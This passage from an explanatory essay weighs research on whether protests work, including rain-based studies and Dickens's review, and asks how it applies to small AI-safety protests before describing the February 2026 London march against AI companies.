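One LessWrong reader worried that a movement that needs large numbers is always tempted to lower its standards, and might recruit people who simply sneer at the technology industry. Elmore thought the comment was itself contemptuous. The reader partly conceded this and said the first few dozen protesters were trustworthy, but worried about who would join if the protests grew.

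### Evidence that protests work

In *Do Protests Work?* (April 2025), Dickens reviewed the best research he could find on protests in general. The main difficulty in measuring a protest's effect is that people protest where a cause is already popular, so a place with large protests might have voted the same way without them. Several studies get round this by comparing places where it rained on the day of a protest with places where it stayed dry, since unexpected rain keeps some protesters at home more or less at random.

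Rain on the day of the 2009 Tea Party protests reduced the later Republican vote by about 1% of the population. The researchers checked hundreds of other dates, and rain on almost none of them had as large an effect. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a similar check because rain a month before the protests began predicted the vote nearly as well as rain during them. Dickens therefore left that study out of his combined estimate.

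He concluded with 90% confidence that protests work in some contexts. The Tea Party and Women's March studies estimated that each protester changed between three and twelve votes. When he added hypothetical studies that found no effect, to allow for unpublished ones, the combined estimate per protester fell by almost half and was no longer statistically significant. He disclosed that he had donated to PauseAI US, through which Elmore organises protests, and that he would prefer to find that protests work.

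This evidence is of little use in judging a protest by 25 people outside an office. Every study Dickens relied on covered large, nationwide American protests. When a reader asked about small ones, he agreed that there was minimal evidence, though he would expect them to work if large ones do. Most of the studies also measured votes. Even at twelve votes each, the protesters at Meta would have changed only 300, and elections don't decide what Meta publishes. His finding about news coverage is more relevant. Dickens was comfortable saying that protests cause coverage, although the studies were weaker, and the protest at Meta did get coverage.

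Elmore commented that she wouldn't have given the review much weight whatever it had found. She doubted that a few historical cases could settle whether protests work, and compared the question to asking whether persuasive writing works. She also thought that protests show commitment, because getting people to come is so hard, and that they strengthen the movement in ways a study of votes wouldn't measure. That is plausible, but it makes it hard to say what would count as a failure.

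European campaigners against genetically modified crops may be a better comparison for a small protest. In the late 1990s they got a lot of coverage with small stunts, and the European Union stopped approving new modified crops for several years. They also had Green allies in several governments, and mad cow disease had already made people nervous about their food. AI campaigners in 2023 had few comparable allies.

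### The London march

On 28 February 2026, protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. About 300 people were there at the peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, and one of the organising groups counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion afterwards. It was the largest AI protest in Britain up to then. A PauseAI protest there the previous summer had drawn only a few dozen people.

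PauseAI ran the march with Pull the Plug, a new group founded by a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion. The marchers were close to the coalition Johnston had wanted in 2023. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were using work like theirs, and many others complained about data centres and their water use. A lecturer who had won a court case against Apple gave a speech about corporate power that hardly mentioned AI.

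The mixture brought in people whom a protest about model weights would probably never have reached. Several of them told Transformer's reporter that they hadn't been following that week's dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. But the mixture also put off at least one marcher who came out of concern about extinction. This marcher thought most of the speeches were generic attacks on big technology companies, disliked a chant telling "techbros" to get back in the basement, and would probably not attend another protest run jointly with groups like that.

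PauseAI's British director, Joseph Miller, told Transformer that the tiny protest eight months earlier had been leading to this one. Small protests may well help a movement grow by giving organisers practice and supporters a way to meet. But AI had become a much bigger part of people's lives by 2026, and Pull the Plug brought its own supporters, so the turnout doesn't show how much the earlier protests contributed. It also doesn't show that anyone outside the movement changed their mind.

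When the march stopped outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted the technology giants to protect their jobs, their data and their children. The crowd shouted "no" each time. Transformer's report doesn't mention anyone talking about model weights.
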